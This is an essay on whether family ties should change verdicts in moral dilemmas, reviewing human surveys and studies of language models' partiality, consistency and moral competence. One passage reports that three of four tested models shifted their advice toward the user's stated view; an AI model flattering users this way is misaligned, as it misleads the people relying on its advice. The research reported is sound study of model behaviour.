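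Valuing a brother more than a stranger can make killing one brother to save five brothers more acceptable than killing one stranger to save five strangers, if people also give some fixed weight to not killing. Without that weight, the family tie would make no difference, because five brothers would still count five times as much as one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stranger's life counts as 100, a brother's as 300, and the rule against killing as 600. Killing one stranger to save five gains 400, which is less than the weight of the rule. Killing one brother to save five gains 1,200, which is more.

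This is only one explanation. People may also feel more entitled to make such a choice within their own family, or suspect that six brothers would have agreed to it in advance. On any of these explanations, giving everyone in a dilemma the same relationship to the decision-maker changes the dilemma, and could change the verdict even though nobody has to choose between a relative and a stranger.

The researchers also asked 94 people whether they would push one stranger to his death from a footbridge to save five of their brothers. Oda (2013) presented the same case to 115 Japanese undergraduates in *Refusal of Killing a Stranger to Save Five Brothers*.

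| Answer | Original study (94) | Japanese students (115) |
|---|---|---|
| Would push | 56.4% | 56.5% |
| Pushing is wrong | 85.1% | 74.8% |
| Not pushing is wrong | 66.0% | 20.9% |
| Would want someone else to push | 73.4% | 65.2% |

Many people evidently said that they would do something they considered wrong. In the original study, 56.4 and 85.1 per cent add up to 141.5, so at least 41.5 per cent must have given both answers. Among the Japanese students, at least 31.3 per cent did. A researcher who asked only "Would you push?" would misreport these people's moral views. By the same arithmetic, at least half of the original group thought it wrong to push and also wrong not to, which is how the firefighter with a daughter in one of the rooms might feel.

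The two groups were equally ready to push, but the Japanese students were much less likely to think it wrong to let the brothers die. Oda suggests that they felt less guilty about leaving things to chance. But they were students answering on paper in classrooms, while the original participants answered online, so culture may not fully explain the difference.

Oda also asked the students for their impressions of two imaginary people, one who would push and one who would not. Students who had refused to push preferred the person who refused. Those who would push had no clear preference, but they expected people in general to prefer the one who refused.

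DeScioli (2016), in *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment*, proposes a theory that would explain this. When two people quarrel, bystanders who each support their own friends and relatives may end up in a feud. If they all oppose whoever did the worse act, they take the same side and the quarrel stays small. DeScioli thinks that moral judgment evolved to help bystanders choose the same side, and that this is why it focuses on what people do rather than who they are. On this theory, bystanders would have little sympathy for a woman who pushes a stranger to save her brothers, because the brothers are not their own relatives.

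The ratings of John are consistent with this, even though participants cared a good deal about who his cousin was. The participants themselves had no tie to either tenant, and they could have applied the same standard to anyone with a cousin down the hall. In Hooker's terms, they were impartially applying a rule that favoured relatives.

### What can a majority show?

Asking people only whether the mother in version B may save her daughter can't show whether they agree with Scheffler, common-sense morality or act consequentialism, because all three allow it. To separate a permission from a duty, a survey must also ask whether she may save the other child. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, makes a similar criticism of trolley studies. Researchers often ask whether killing one person to save five is acceptable and call everyone who says yes a utilitarian, although a utilitarian thinks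 that it is required.

Kahane adds that these supposed utilitarians are not especially impartial, because their answers change when the people at risk are relatives or compatriots. In his research with colleagues, people who were readier to sacrifice one for several were no more likely than others to reject the idea that family comes first, or to want to give money to the distant poor. The 77 per cent who would flip the switch when the victim is a stranger therefore do not share Godwin's view about the fire.

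McManus et al. mainly report how good and trustworthy the helper seemed, which does not establish whether people thought the act was right. Railton could accept all of those ratings, because he thinks a person can do the right thing and still be hard to like. Such ratings would be a problem for a consequentialist only if he also believed that good people always do what has the best results.

Survey results also depend on who takes part. McManus's participants all lived in the United States, as did Lee and Holyoak's. McManus and his colleagues expect the preference for helping kin over strangers to be stronger in societies that rank duties to relatives above justice. They add that people in some societies might see helping a stranger as a waste of scarce resources, even when nobody else needs help. If they are right, the majority view in one country could be a minority view in another, and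 anyone who thinks the majority is right would have to specify which country's majority they mean.

Even a worldwide majority could be mistaken, as majorities have been about slavery. No survey could have refuted Godwin, who wanted to change what people thought. But many philosophers treat their own reactions to imaginary cases as evidence, so they are in a weak position to dismiss surveys altogether. Kahane (2013) argues that if moral intuitions are reliable, psychological findings about them should help justify or undermine moral principles. A philosopher who relies on an intuition has usually assumed something about what prompts it, and experiments can show that this assumption is false. If intuitions are unreliable, as Chappell and Meissner suspect in the case of partiality, surveys of them are poor evidence about what is right, and so is the philosopher's own conviction that the mother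 should save her daughter.

Kolodny holds that relationships matter because of their history, so on his view John should have almost no special reason to help a cousin with whom he has shared nothing. Many participants still thought better of John for helping her. If their intuitions are a guide, kinship may count for something by itself. Kolodny could answer that John once knew the cousin, since he has not seen her "in years", and that participants imagined childhood holidays together. A further experiment could test this by using a cousin John has never met.

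## How do language models respond when a stranger becomes a relative?

Anyone who reads two versions of a dilemma can see what has changed between them, so Bleske-Rechek and colleagues showed each person at the farmers' market only one. Researchers can give a language model both versions by starting a new conversation for each question, and they can repeat this many times to count how often the family tie changes the answer. Most of the published tests, however, are about breaking a rule for a relative or reporting a relative to the police, not about whom to rescue.

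### Breaking a rule for a relative

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) built a dataset called Contextual MoralChoice. They started from existing dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law". The rules come from Bernard Gert, who also supplied the definition of impartiality. Sauter and Schirmer used GPT-4o to draft edited versions of the dilemmas, which they checked by hand. In 178 of these edits, the person who would benefit from the rule-breaking becomes someone close to the decision-maker.

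In one dilemma, a criminal gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the model must choose whether to kill the gang's leader, which is the only way to save them. In the edited version, the hostages are "your family".

Sauter and Schirmer put each version to a model 60 times, using three ways of asking the question, two orders for the options and ten repetitions. They then calculated

shift = share of rule-breaking answers after the edit − share before it.

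As an invented example, suppose a model chooses to kill the leader in 18 of 60 answers when the hostages are strangers and in 24 of 60 when they are family. The shares are 0.30 and 0.40, so the shift is 0.10. A shift of zero would mean the family tie made no difference, and a negative shift would mean the model was less willing to break the rule for family.

They tested 22 models in November 2025. The averages below cover the 108 dilemmas that had every kind of edit.

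| Company | Models | Average shift for a relative or friend |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 0.049 |
| Mistral, including models that others built on Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, OpenHermes 2.5, Zephyr 7B | 0.045 |
| Alibaba | Qwen1.5 7B, Qwen2 7B, Qwen3 4B and 8B | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM 7B, V3, V3.1 | 0.072 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 0.058 |
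| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 | 0.067 |

Across all 22 models, changing a stranger to a relative raised the share of rule-breaking answers by an average of about 0.05, or one extra answer in twenty. Spelling out the good that breaking the rule would do raised the share by about 0.10, and describing the victims' suffering vividly raised it by about 0.06.

A model's size seems to matter more than which company made it. Making the stranger a relative raised the share by an average of 0.031 in the open models with fewer than ten billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and by an average of 0.107 in DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, which have 671 billion each. Across the 22 models, the increase was 0.157 for the rule against depriving people of pleasure but only 0.041 for the rule against killing.

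An average shift of 0.05 could mean that the family tie reversed a few answers or slightly changed many. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test edits that should make no moral difference, so some of the shift could also be ordinary instability. But instability alone would presumably push some models toward breaking the rule and others away from it, and all 22 moved toward breaking it. The strict models moved about as far as the lenient ones.

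The researchers had switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some models can do before answering. When they switched it on for two models, the shift for relatives fell from 0.047 to 0.033 in GPT-5.1 and from 0.061 to 0.051 in Qwen3-8B. These changes are too small to show that reasoning makes a model more impartial.

### Did the same cases move people?

Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom read one version of each dilemma. In the original versions, 57 per cent of answers favoured breaking the rule. The family tie raised that share by 12.2 percentage points, more than vivid suffering (10.5) or explicit benefits (8.3). For most of the models, explicit benefits had the largest effect.

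The order of these effects among people is uncertain, because the margins of error overlap a good deal (0.05 to 0.19 for the family tie and 0.04 to 0.13 for explicit benefits). Participants were also told to go with their gut feeling, which Sauter and Schirmer suggest may have weakened the effect of explicit benefits, since people are more likely to weigh these when they stop to think. Most participants were Europeans under 35, so the result may not hold for other groups.

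The researchers calculated a rank correlation for each model to test whether the dilemmas that shifted people's judgments most also shifted the model's most. A correlation of 1 means the dilemmas fall in the same order for people and the model, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. For the family edits, the correlation was 0.468 for Qwen2 7B, 0.429 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.275 for GPT-4.1, 0.091 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.026 for GPT-5.1 and −0.235 for Mistral 7B.

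The survey is too small to show that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are unusually unlike people in how they respond to family ties, although these figures seem to suggest it. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only Qwen2 7B reached that level, and we would expect about one of 22 models to do so by luck. The human results for each dilemma are also imprecise. If the survey divided the 132 people evenly among four versions, only 33 answered each one, and two groups of that size can easily differ by ten percentage points by chance. So even a model that responded exactly as people do might have shown a weak correlation.

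The researchers' comparison of individual dilemmas is more suggestive. People's answers changed a lot when the family tie made the decision-maker a carer rather than an observer, as when the person who needed an illegal act was the decision-maker's parent. Many models' answers changed less in these cases. When kinship did not override a professional duty, people hardly changed their answers, but models often did. The people's answers resemble how McManus's participants judged Debbie, the professor with a cousin's daughter among her students. People seem to have views about when a family tie should count, while the models may have been responding to the mere mention of a relative.

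### Turning the effect up and down

Sauter and Schirmer then tried to control the effect in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for the stranger and family versions of each dilemma and subtracted one from the other. They averaged these differences over 106 dilemmas, giving more weight to those in which the family tie had made the model more likely to break the rule. This average is a direction in the model's activations that roughly corresponds to the change from stranger to relative.

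They then added a multiple of this direction to one of the model's middle layers while it answered new dilemmas about relatives. On their fitted line, the shift is 0.058 without steering and rises by about 0.017 for each increase of one in the multiple. At +5 the shift would be about 0.14, slightly more than the 0.122 found among people. At −5 it would be about −0.03, so the model would be a little less willing to break a rule for a relative than it originally was for a stranger. Steering lowered the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics by one to three percentage points.

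The researchers also tried instructing the model either to treat everyone in the story as having equal standing or to remember that people often owe more to those close to them. These instructions changed the answers about relatives less than adding or subtracting the direction did.

It is less clear what the direction represents. Adding it also made the model more likely to break rules in the original dilemmas, which involved no relatives. Sauter and Schirmer regard this as simulating the family tie, but a direction that just encouraged rule-breaking would have the same effect, and they gave more weight to dilemmas in which rule-breaking had increased. A good test would use dilemmas in which breaking the rule would hurt the relative. If the direction represents concern for family, adding it should make the model keep the rule in those cases.

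Sauter and Schirmer think a legal system might need less of this kind of sensitivity and a personal assistant more, but they leave open how sensitive a model ought to be. Cottingham made a similar distinction between a judge at work and the same person at home.

### Reporting a relative

Lee and Holyoak found that people were less willing to report a brother than a stranger. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presents a similar case to six models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B A3B Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1. Someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. Each crime has four levels of severity. The assaults range from a shove in a hallway to an attack that leaves the victim in hospital with fractures.

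The researchers asked three questions about each case: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?" With several wordings of each crime and each relationship, this came to 1,296 prompts, which they ran three times.

When asked whether reporting is right, all six models had a median reporting rate above 0.9. When asked what people do, their rates were much lower, varied widely, and fell as the culprit became closer to the witness. The models' answers about what they would do themselves were much more like their answers about what is right than their predictions about people.

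For example, o3-mini said it is right to report a best friend who is burgling a house, because "personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act". When asked whether people do report such a friend, it said no, citing loyalty and the pain of betrayal.

The researchers call the gap an inconsistency, but people can consistently think that others ought to report their friends and usually don't. A strict moralist would give both answers, and Lee and Holyoak's results suggest that the prediction about people is at least roughly right. The researchers' own check on the predictions is less helpful, because they had four people assess 80 of the cases but asked them whether each crime should be reported, not whether people would report it.

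The answers to "Do you report it?" are harder to interpret because the culprit in the main template is the witness's sibling or friend ("their sibling"), but the question is about "you". A model could reasonably answer as an onlooker unrelated to anyone in the story. Its answer would then match its judgment of what is right, since no loyalty would conflict with that judgment. To test a model's own partiality, the culprit would have to be "your sibling".

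Asking whether it is right to report a brother also leaves out whether it is wrong not to report him, the question that matters most in a dispute about loyalty. Someone can think that reporting him is right and that keeping quiet is permissible. A model that answers yes may therefore still think the sister who hides him does nothing wrong, and it may still give the family tie some weight.

The researchers also counted words associated with different moral values in the models' explanations. Fairness words were common in answers about what is right, and loyalty words were common in answers about what people do. But their list counts "right" as a fairness word, and the question was "Is it right to report?", so some of the apparent concern for fairness may come from models repeating the question.

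### Impartiality in the abstract

A model that strongly supports impartial principles might give less weight to relatives. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) measured that support with a questionnaire that Kahane and colleagues developed for people. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. Five statements concern impartial beneficence, the idea that we should do as much good as possible for everyone, even when it requires personal sacrifice. One of them, which is close to Peter Singer's argument, is that it is wrong to keep money you don't need when you could give it to an effective charity. Four more concern instrumental harm, which means harming some people for the greater good.

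The researchers tested 15 models. They gave the instructions in six versions, some with the scale reversed, to reduce the influence of wording, and repeated each question ten times. The table shows the average agreement for eight of the models and for the 282 people in the original study.

| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
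| Llama 3 8B | 5.49 | Too inconsistent to average |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| **People** | **3.65** | **3.31** |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most of the models strongly endorse impartial beneficence, but mainly the smaller ones do. GPT-4 scored about the same as people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored lower. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to how newer models would answer.

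They are also a poor guide to how someone would judge the fire. A person could agree that she should give her spare money to charity and still believe that she must save her daughter before two strangers, which is close to Hooker's view. Someone else might reject the statement about money because she thinks people may spend what they earn as they like, yet think that a rescuer should toss a coin between her own daughter and a stranger. The questionnaire would give this second person a low score for impartiality, even though her judgment about the rescue is impartial.

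### Saving a friend or a child

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a case closer to a rescue in *Pull or Not to Pull?*. They gave models from mid-2025 27 trolley problems from a website where the public had also voted. In one, the trolley is heading for your best friend, and you can divert it so that it kills someone else. About 75 per cent of more than ten million votes were for diverting it. Among the models, only Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 diverted it. The other ten (o3, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Grok 3 Mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3) did not.

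Ding and colleagues describe this case in two ways, so it may not be the strong evidence of impartiality it looks like. Their list of problems has one stranger on the other track, while their discussion of the results has five. If there was one, refusing to divert the trolley would show that the friendship was not enough to justify killing a stranger, but if there were five, a model that refused may only have been saving the larger number. Every model was willing to kill one person to save five in the ordinary trolley problem, so none refused to kill in all circumstances.

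The models' answers depended heavily on their instructions. Ding and colleagues told each model that it was an ethics expert, and in some runs also gave it a moral outlook to guide it. The models saved the friend in 81 per cent of answers when that outlook was family loyalty, and in 13 per cent when it was fairness and equality. A company that deploys a model could therefore largely determine how it answers such dilemmas with a sentence of instructions. Ding and colleagues count kinship among the "morally irrelevant" features of a dilemma, which assumes, as Godwin did, that a person's being "my" relative is no reason to favour them.

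The most direct question about a rescue comes from an informal poll on a website run by the startup Opper, where anyone can put a question to many models at once. According to Opper's *Show HN* announcement, the models answer independently and without background instructions. In the *AI Roundtable Poll*, a user asked four models whether they would save their own child or two strangers. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast all chose the child. They made the same choice when Opper polled them about ten strangers.

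Each poll records only one answer per model, so it can't show how consistently the model would give that answer. The models were also asked what they would do, rather than what is right, although all four defended the choice as right or natural. Still, these are the newest models tested here, and their agreement is striking. Saving one's child over ten strangers means giving the child more than ten times a stranger's weight, which would also be enough to save the mother in Godwin's fire. The polls didn't go above ten strangers, so they don't show whether the models would ever leave the child.

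The models differed more in their reasons than in their votes. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 relied mainly on a parent's special duty, as common-sense morality does. Grok 4.1 Fast cited evolution and shared genes, a reason that would not apply to an adopted child. In the poll about ten strangers, Claude Opus 4.6 quoted Bernard Williams's phrase "one thought too many" but then added that societies do better when parents reliably protect their children, which is the kind of further justification Williams objected to.

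The polls and Ding and colleagues' results point in opposite directions, but they can't be compared because they differ in whether the loved one is a child or a friend, whether strangers are left to die or killed, and the generation of the models. Neither includes version B, in which a single stranger the same age as the daughter is in the other room.

No one in the polls asked about a parent who saves the strangers, so it is uncertain whether the models were defending a duty to save one's child or only permission to do so. GPT-5.4's remark that failing one's child would be "a uniquely serious moral betrayal" suggests a duty.

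## Does replacing a stranger with the decision-maker's child preserve the meaning of a dilemma?

All 22 models that Sauter and Schirmer tested became more willing to break a moral rule when the person who would benefit was a relative. Testers cannot call this a fault without knowing the right answer, and cases like the burning house have no established right answer. Many researchers therefore look for contradictions by asking a model the same question twice, changing a detail that should not matter, and counting how often the answer changes.

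### Errors without an answer key

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops this approach for systems whose decisions people cannot check. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup. Nobody can say yet whether that is a good forecast, but the model must also give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage, since no team wins the tournament without doing so. If it gives a lower figure, one of the two forecasts is wrong, though we can't tell which.

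In general, if some inputs stand in a relation P, and the true answers must then stand in a relation Q, the model's own answers should stand in Q as well:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …),

where f(x) is the model's answer to x. In the football case, P holds because winning the cup entails surviving the group stage, and Q says that the second probability is at least as high as the first.

Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. Mirroring a position, so that White holds Black's pieces and Black holds White's, makes no difference to who is winning. On a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), the engine's evaluation moved by more than 0.05 in only 0.4 per cent of 400,000 mirrored positions. Rotating or flipping a board that has no pawns also makes no difference to who is winning, but it moved the evaluation by that much in 20.2 per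 cent of 200,000 positions. A beginner can see from this that the engine made a mistake, without knowing which evaluation was right. Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to make bail decisions, and it was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

Software testers had long used the same method under the name metamorphic testing, and researchers have since applied it to forecasting and ethics. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change which one a model chose. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports 129,156 judgments by four models. Surface edits reversed 7.5 per cent of them, which is within the 4 to 13 per cent of judgments that changed when the models saw the same text again.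 Telling the same story from another point of view produced 24.3 per cent instability.

A model can pass every consistency check and still be wrong each time. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) cites a study in which models' consistency across paraphrases had little or no correlation with their accuracy. Fluri and colleagues assume that a true answer exists, even if nobody knows it. But some dilemmas may have two defensible answers, and a model that switches between them isn't necessarily wrong either time.

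Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, reply that a reversal is still a sign of bad reasoning if nothing relevant has changed. They compare it to a model that answers 4 to 3 + 1 but 5 to 1 + 3. In 48,000 simulated conversations with four models, a user's remark about the weather did not change the advice, but presenting the same two considerations in the opposite order reversed it in 13 to 22 per cent of cases. A model that favours whichever reason came last gives poor advice, even on a question with two good answers.

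### What makes an edit harmless?

Write V(x) for the verdict on a dilemma x, T(x) for the same dilemma after an edit, and R(x) for all the morally relevant facts in x. The invariance test is then

if R(T(x)) = R(x), then V(T(x)) = V(x).

When a verdict changes, either the model has made a mistake or the edit changed R. In chess, the rules determine what belongs in R, so anyone who knows them can tell that the mirrored board is the same position. Ethics has no such rules, so whoever designs the test has to decide what belongs in R, which amounts to choosing a theory of which facts matter.

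The condition also doesn't require a relevant edit to change the verdict, because other facts can outweigh the one that changed. A mother's tie to her daughter might matter a great deal and still be outweighed by a thousand strangers. So a model that keeps its verdict after a swap has not necessarily ignored the tie.

Kilov and colleagues point out that their invariance test doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model's answer is good. However, someone must still judge whether the edits are irrelevant. They had GPT-5.4 add irrelevant details to moral vignettes, screened the results with a dictionary of moral vocabulary, and asked two experts to check a sample. After 30 cases, the experts agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. Godwin and Williams would have disagreed about that if the addition had been "she is his wife".

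*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes to measure a model's moral competence by structural conditions, before anyone decides which values the model should have. This approach is appealing because people disagree about values, and it probably works for edits like relabelling the options. It can't work for replacing a stranger with the decision-maker's child, because judging whether that edit preserves the dilemma's meaning requires a view on whether family ties should affect the decision.

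*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. One obstacle it identifies to evaluating competence is that a model may imitate moral reasoning it has read. The burning house dilemma is especially vulnerable to this because people have been writing about it for two centuries. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended saving one's child with the phrase "one thought too many", it may have been repeating a well-known line.

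Another obstacle in the roadmap described by UAB Reporter (2026) is moral multidimensionality, meaning that many facts about a situation can bear on what is right. Under the roadmap, testers would vary many details in each question, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when it hides a surprise party, so the party is relevant, whereas the day of the week on which the lie is told is not.

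Those two details are easy to classify as morally relevant or irrelevant, but researchers have classified the family tie in opposite ways. Ding and colleagues treat it as irrelevant. Sauter and Schirmer treat it as relevant, and give the example of a law-abiding citizen who would not smuggle medicine for a stranger but might for his own child. They waver a little, though, since they also call the effect a "partiality bias". To show how a new fact can change a verdict, Tennant and colleagues describe someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee and learns on the way that their child has had a medical emergency, which makes keeping the promise unacceptable. That verdict is so easy to accept because the child is their own.

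### The swap, view by view

Suppose a nine-year-old stranger is in the left room of the burning house, and an edit makes her the rescuer's daughter. The right room holds either one or two other nine-year-olds. The verdict is whether saving the child on the left is required, permitted or wrong. For simplicity, assume that a rescuer with no ties must save the larger number, which Taurek would deny.

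The swap seems to change nothing for a strict act consequentialist. The rescuer may save either child when there is one on each side, and she must save the two when there are two on the right, whether or not the child on the left is her own.

But grief and guilt are consequences too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child's death is a loss of 100, including her parents' grief. If the rescuer leaves the other child behind, the loss is 100. If she leaves her daughter, her guilt at having run past the door adds, say, 5, for a loss of 105. The strict view had allowed her to save either child, but this small difference means it now requires her to save her daughter. With two children on the right, saving her daughter means a loss of 200 and leaving her means a loss of 105, so the verdict doesn't change.

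Dependence can also be a reason to save the daughter. A badly burnt nine-year-old will need years of care, and the rescuer knows she is ready to provide it for her daughter but knows nothing about the other child's home. A tester could add a sentence ruling all of this out, but a mother who would feel no worse about leaving her daughter than about leaving a stranger is unusual, and a model might reasonably judge her differently.

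Many tests ask a model to pick a room instead of giving a verdict, which makes changes in its answers harder to interpret. Suppose a model picks the left room half the time when both children are strangers, and every time when the child on the left is the rescuer's daughter. A strict consequentialist who ignores side effects permits either choice in both versions, so she can't object. Only someone who thinks a family tie must not decide even between otherwise equal options, perhaps because the rescuer owes both children a coin toss, can call the change an error.

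Fluri and colleagues mostly use "hard constraints", rules whose every violation is a real mistake. They also allow looser rules if a person vets each violation. For the family swap, however, that person would have to decide whether parents may favor their own child, a judgment the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

Indirect consequentialists such as Railton and Hare judge the act much as the strict view does, but they can excuse the rescuer after the swap. With two children on the right, a model that wrote "wrong" before the swap and "wrong, but who could blame her?" after it would match their view both times, though a careless scorer might record a change of verdict.

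Under Hooker's rule consequentialism, the verdict itself depends on whether the child is the decision-maker's own. When there is one child on each side, replacing a stranger with the decision-maker's child changes saving that child from permitted to required. When there are two children on the other side, the replacement probably changes saving the one from wrong to permitted.

Under Scheffler's prerogative, the swap changes nothing when there is one child on each side, since the rescuer may save either child before and after it. Under the invented figures used earlier, it changes what she may do only when there are two or three strangers on the right. If the child on the left is also a stranger, she loses almost nothing when that child dies, so the extra weight Scheffler lets her give her own losses makes no difference, and she must save the larger group. If the child is her daughter, she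 may save her instead. With four strangers on the right, saving the child on the left is wrong both before and after the swap.

Someone who believes in special obligations thinks the swap must change the verdict in version B. On this view, a model that still answers "she may save either" fails to account for the most important fact in the case. With two children on the right, saving the one on the left goes from wrong to required, or at least permitted, once that child is hers.

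For Wolf, much depends on which question is asked. When the numbers are close, replacing the stranger with the mother's daughter may change the moral verdict. When the numbers are far enough apart that morality forbids saving even the daughter, the swap doesn't change the answer to "Is it wrong?" It might still change the answer to "What should she do, all things considered?", because the mother, unlike a rescuer with no ties, has a reason to wonder whether the act's wrongness settles what she should do.

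The entries show the verdict on saving the child in the left room, before the swap and after it.

| View | One child on the right | Two children on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Act consequentialism, ignoring side effects | Permitted, then permitted | Wrong, then wrong |
| Act consequentialism, counting the mother's guilt | Permitted, then required | Wrong, then wrong |
| Railton and Hare, ignoring side effects | Permitted, then permitted | Wrong, then wrong but excusable |
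| Hooker's best code | Permitted, then required | Wrong, then probably permitted |
| Scheffler's prerogative | Permitted, then permitted | Wrong, then permitted |
| Special obligation | Permitted, then required | Wrong, then required or at least permitted |
| Wolf | Permitted, then permitted | Wrong, then perhaps permitted; if still wrong, she may have good reason to do it |

A tester who scores every changed verdict as an error is siding with Godwin. Scoring every unchanged verdict as an error rules out Scheffler's view in the left-hand column, even though he clearly thinks that family matters.

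### Whose child is it?

Test designers can easily confuse the decision-maker's child with somebody else's child. Changing "a man" in the left room to "a child" gives the person in danger more years to lose and less chance of getting out alone, but it gives the rescuer no tie to that person. The survey at the farmers' market showed that most people react to these differences in age and vulnerability, and a consequentialist has reason to react too. These reactions don't bear on partiality, because any rescuer would have the same reasons for them.

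If the original dilemma already describes a nine-year-old stranger, the words "she is Mr Okafor's daughter" add almost nothing, since every nine-year-old is somebody's child. They might remind a reader that a father will grieve, but the other child presumably has parents too. Special obligations don't apply unless the rescuer is Mr Okafor or a close friend of his.

The child may also belong to the person asking the question. Suppose a father asks a chatbot whether a firefighter who reached only one of two rooms did wrong by leaving the father's son in the other. The boy is the user's son, not the firefighter's, so the firefighter had no special obligation to him beyond the professional duty owed to both children. A kind answer would be worded with the father's loss in mind, but its verdict on the firefighter should be the same one a stranger would get. A model might easily get this wrong.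 Three of the four models that Tennant and colleagues tested moved their advice toward whatever view the user had expressed, by 2 to 6.5 per cent on average.

Replacing "a stranger" with "your child" in a dilemma gives the decision-maker a family tie only if "you" refers to the decision-maker.

### Who is deciding?

When a father asks an AI for advice, he is the decision-maker. Suppose he has one free evening and can either help his daughter revise for an exam or teach four children at a local charity. His tie to his daughter is a fact about his situation, like his debts or a promise he has made. Philosophers dispute how much it should count, and an adviser may tell him so. But an adviser who silently treated her as just another pupil would be answering a different question from the one he asked. The same largely applies when the AI acts for him. If he tells it to buy the last dose of a drug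 for his daughter, it is spending his money and acting on his partiality, not its own.

But when the AI itself allocates help, as a public official would, replacing a stranger with the decision-maker's child should not change the allocation. The roadmap's example, according to UAB Reporter, is a system that decides who receives organ transplants. Because such a system has no children, the nearest equivalent would be the daughter of the engineer who built it or of the official who oversees it. She should wait her turn like everyone else, for the same reasons that a civil servant should not give contracts to friends.

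An official system can still take family relationships into account. If a dispatch program has data showing that a mother is already running to her daughter's room, it should probably send the crew to the other child. It would use the relationship to predict what the mother will do, and it would do the same for any mother.

The prompt that researchers use most is also the hardest to interpret. It asks the model what "you" would do and says that the hostages are "your family". A model has no family, so it might predict or act out what a human parent would do, say what such a parent ought to do, or answer for itself, as a system with no family ties. Each reading calls for a different response to the swap, and we can't tell from the answer which one the model used. Answers in the footbridge studies also showed that "I would" is not the same as "one should".

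These roles differ by more than the degrees of sensitivity Sauter and Schirmer had in mind. Changing the verdict is a mistake on nearly any view in the allocation case, but in the advice case only if Godwin was right.

### A judge with no children

The best argument for treating the swap as neutral is that an AI judging the dilemma has no bond with either child. If partiality is legitimate at all, it is legitimate because of a bond, so the AI should not adopt a preference that nothing in its own position supports. The argument is appealing for the same reason that two families in a dispute want an outsider who belongs to neither family.

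The argument is right about the judge's own preferences. An AI that favoured the girl in the left room because it liked her would be a bad judge. But it is being asked what the mother may do. A judge who has never borrowed money can still rule that a debtor must repay his creditor. In the same way, a judge without children can find, without being partial herself, that the mother has a reason to save her daughter, if parents have such reasons. But she must be ready to say the same about the other child's mother if that mother were the one at the door.

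A defender of the neutral swap could argue that a widely used AI is more like a legislator than a friend, because a friend advises one mother and the AI advises millions of parents. A legislator should not take each parent's side in turn. This argument is partly right. If the same system advises both parents in Parfit's example and tells each to help her own child, both children end up worse off than if it had told the parents to cooperate. The AI can coordinate the parents, who could not coordinate themselves, so it should tell each to help the other's child. But a good legislator would not tell all parents to treat their children as strangers, for the reasons Hooker gives.

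An AI that leaves the family tie out because people disagree about partiality still takes a side. It accepts Godwin's claim that there is no magic in the word "my", and most parents who asked it for advice would find its answer controversial. An adviser who wants to stay neutral can say that many people think the mother must save her daughter, that a few think the tie should count for nothing, and that the two groups would give different advice if there were two children in the other room.

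Haas and colleagues call this sort of disagreement moral pluralism. They treat it as the third obstacle and argue that AI deployed around the world needs a new standard. According to UAB Reporter, the researchers also think testers may need culture-specific evaluations. That is sensible for family ties, within limits, because a test written in one country could count ordinary decency in another as bias.

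Separate tests for separate cultures would not settle the burning-house case, though. Godwin and Parr were both British contemporaries, and a committee writing a single British answer key in 1800 would have had to choose between their views. The committee could instead list, for each case, the verdicts each view allows before and after the swap. It could then see which views a model's answers fit, and count as errors only the answers that fit none.

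## Which relationship swaps can expose an AI's errors without settling the dispute?

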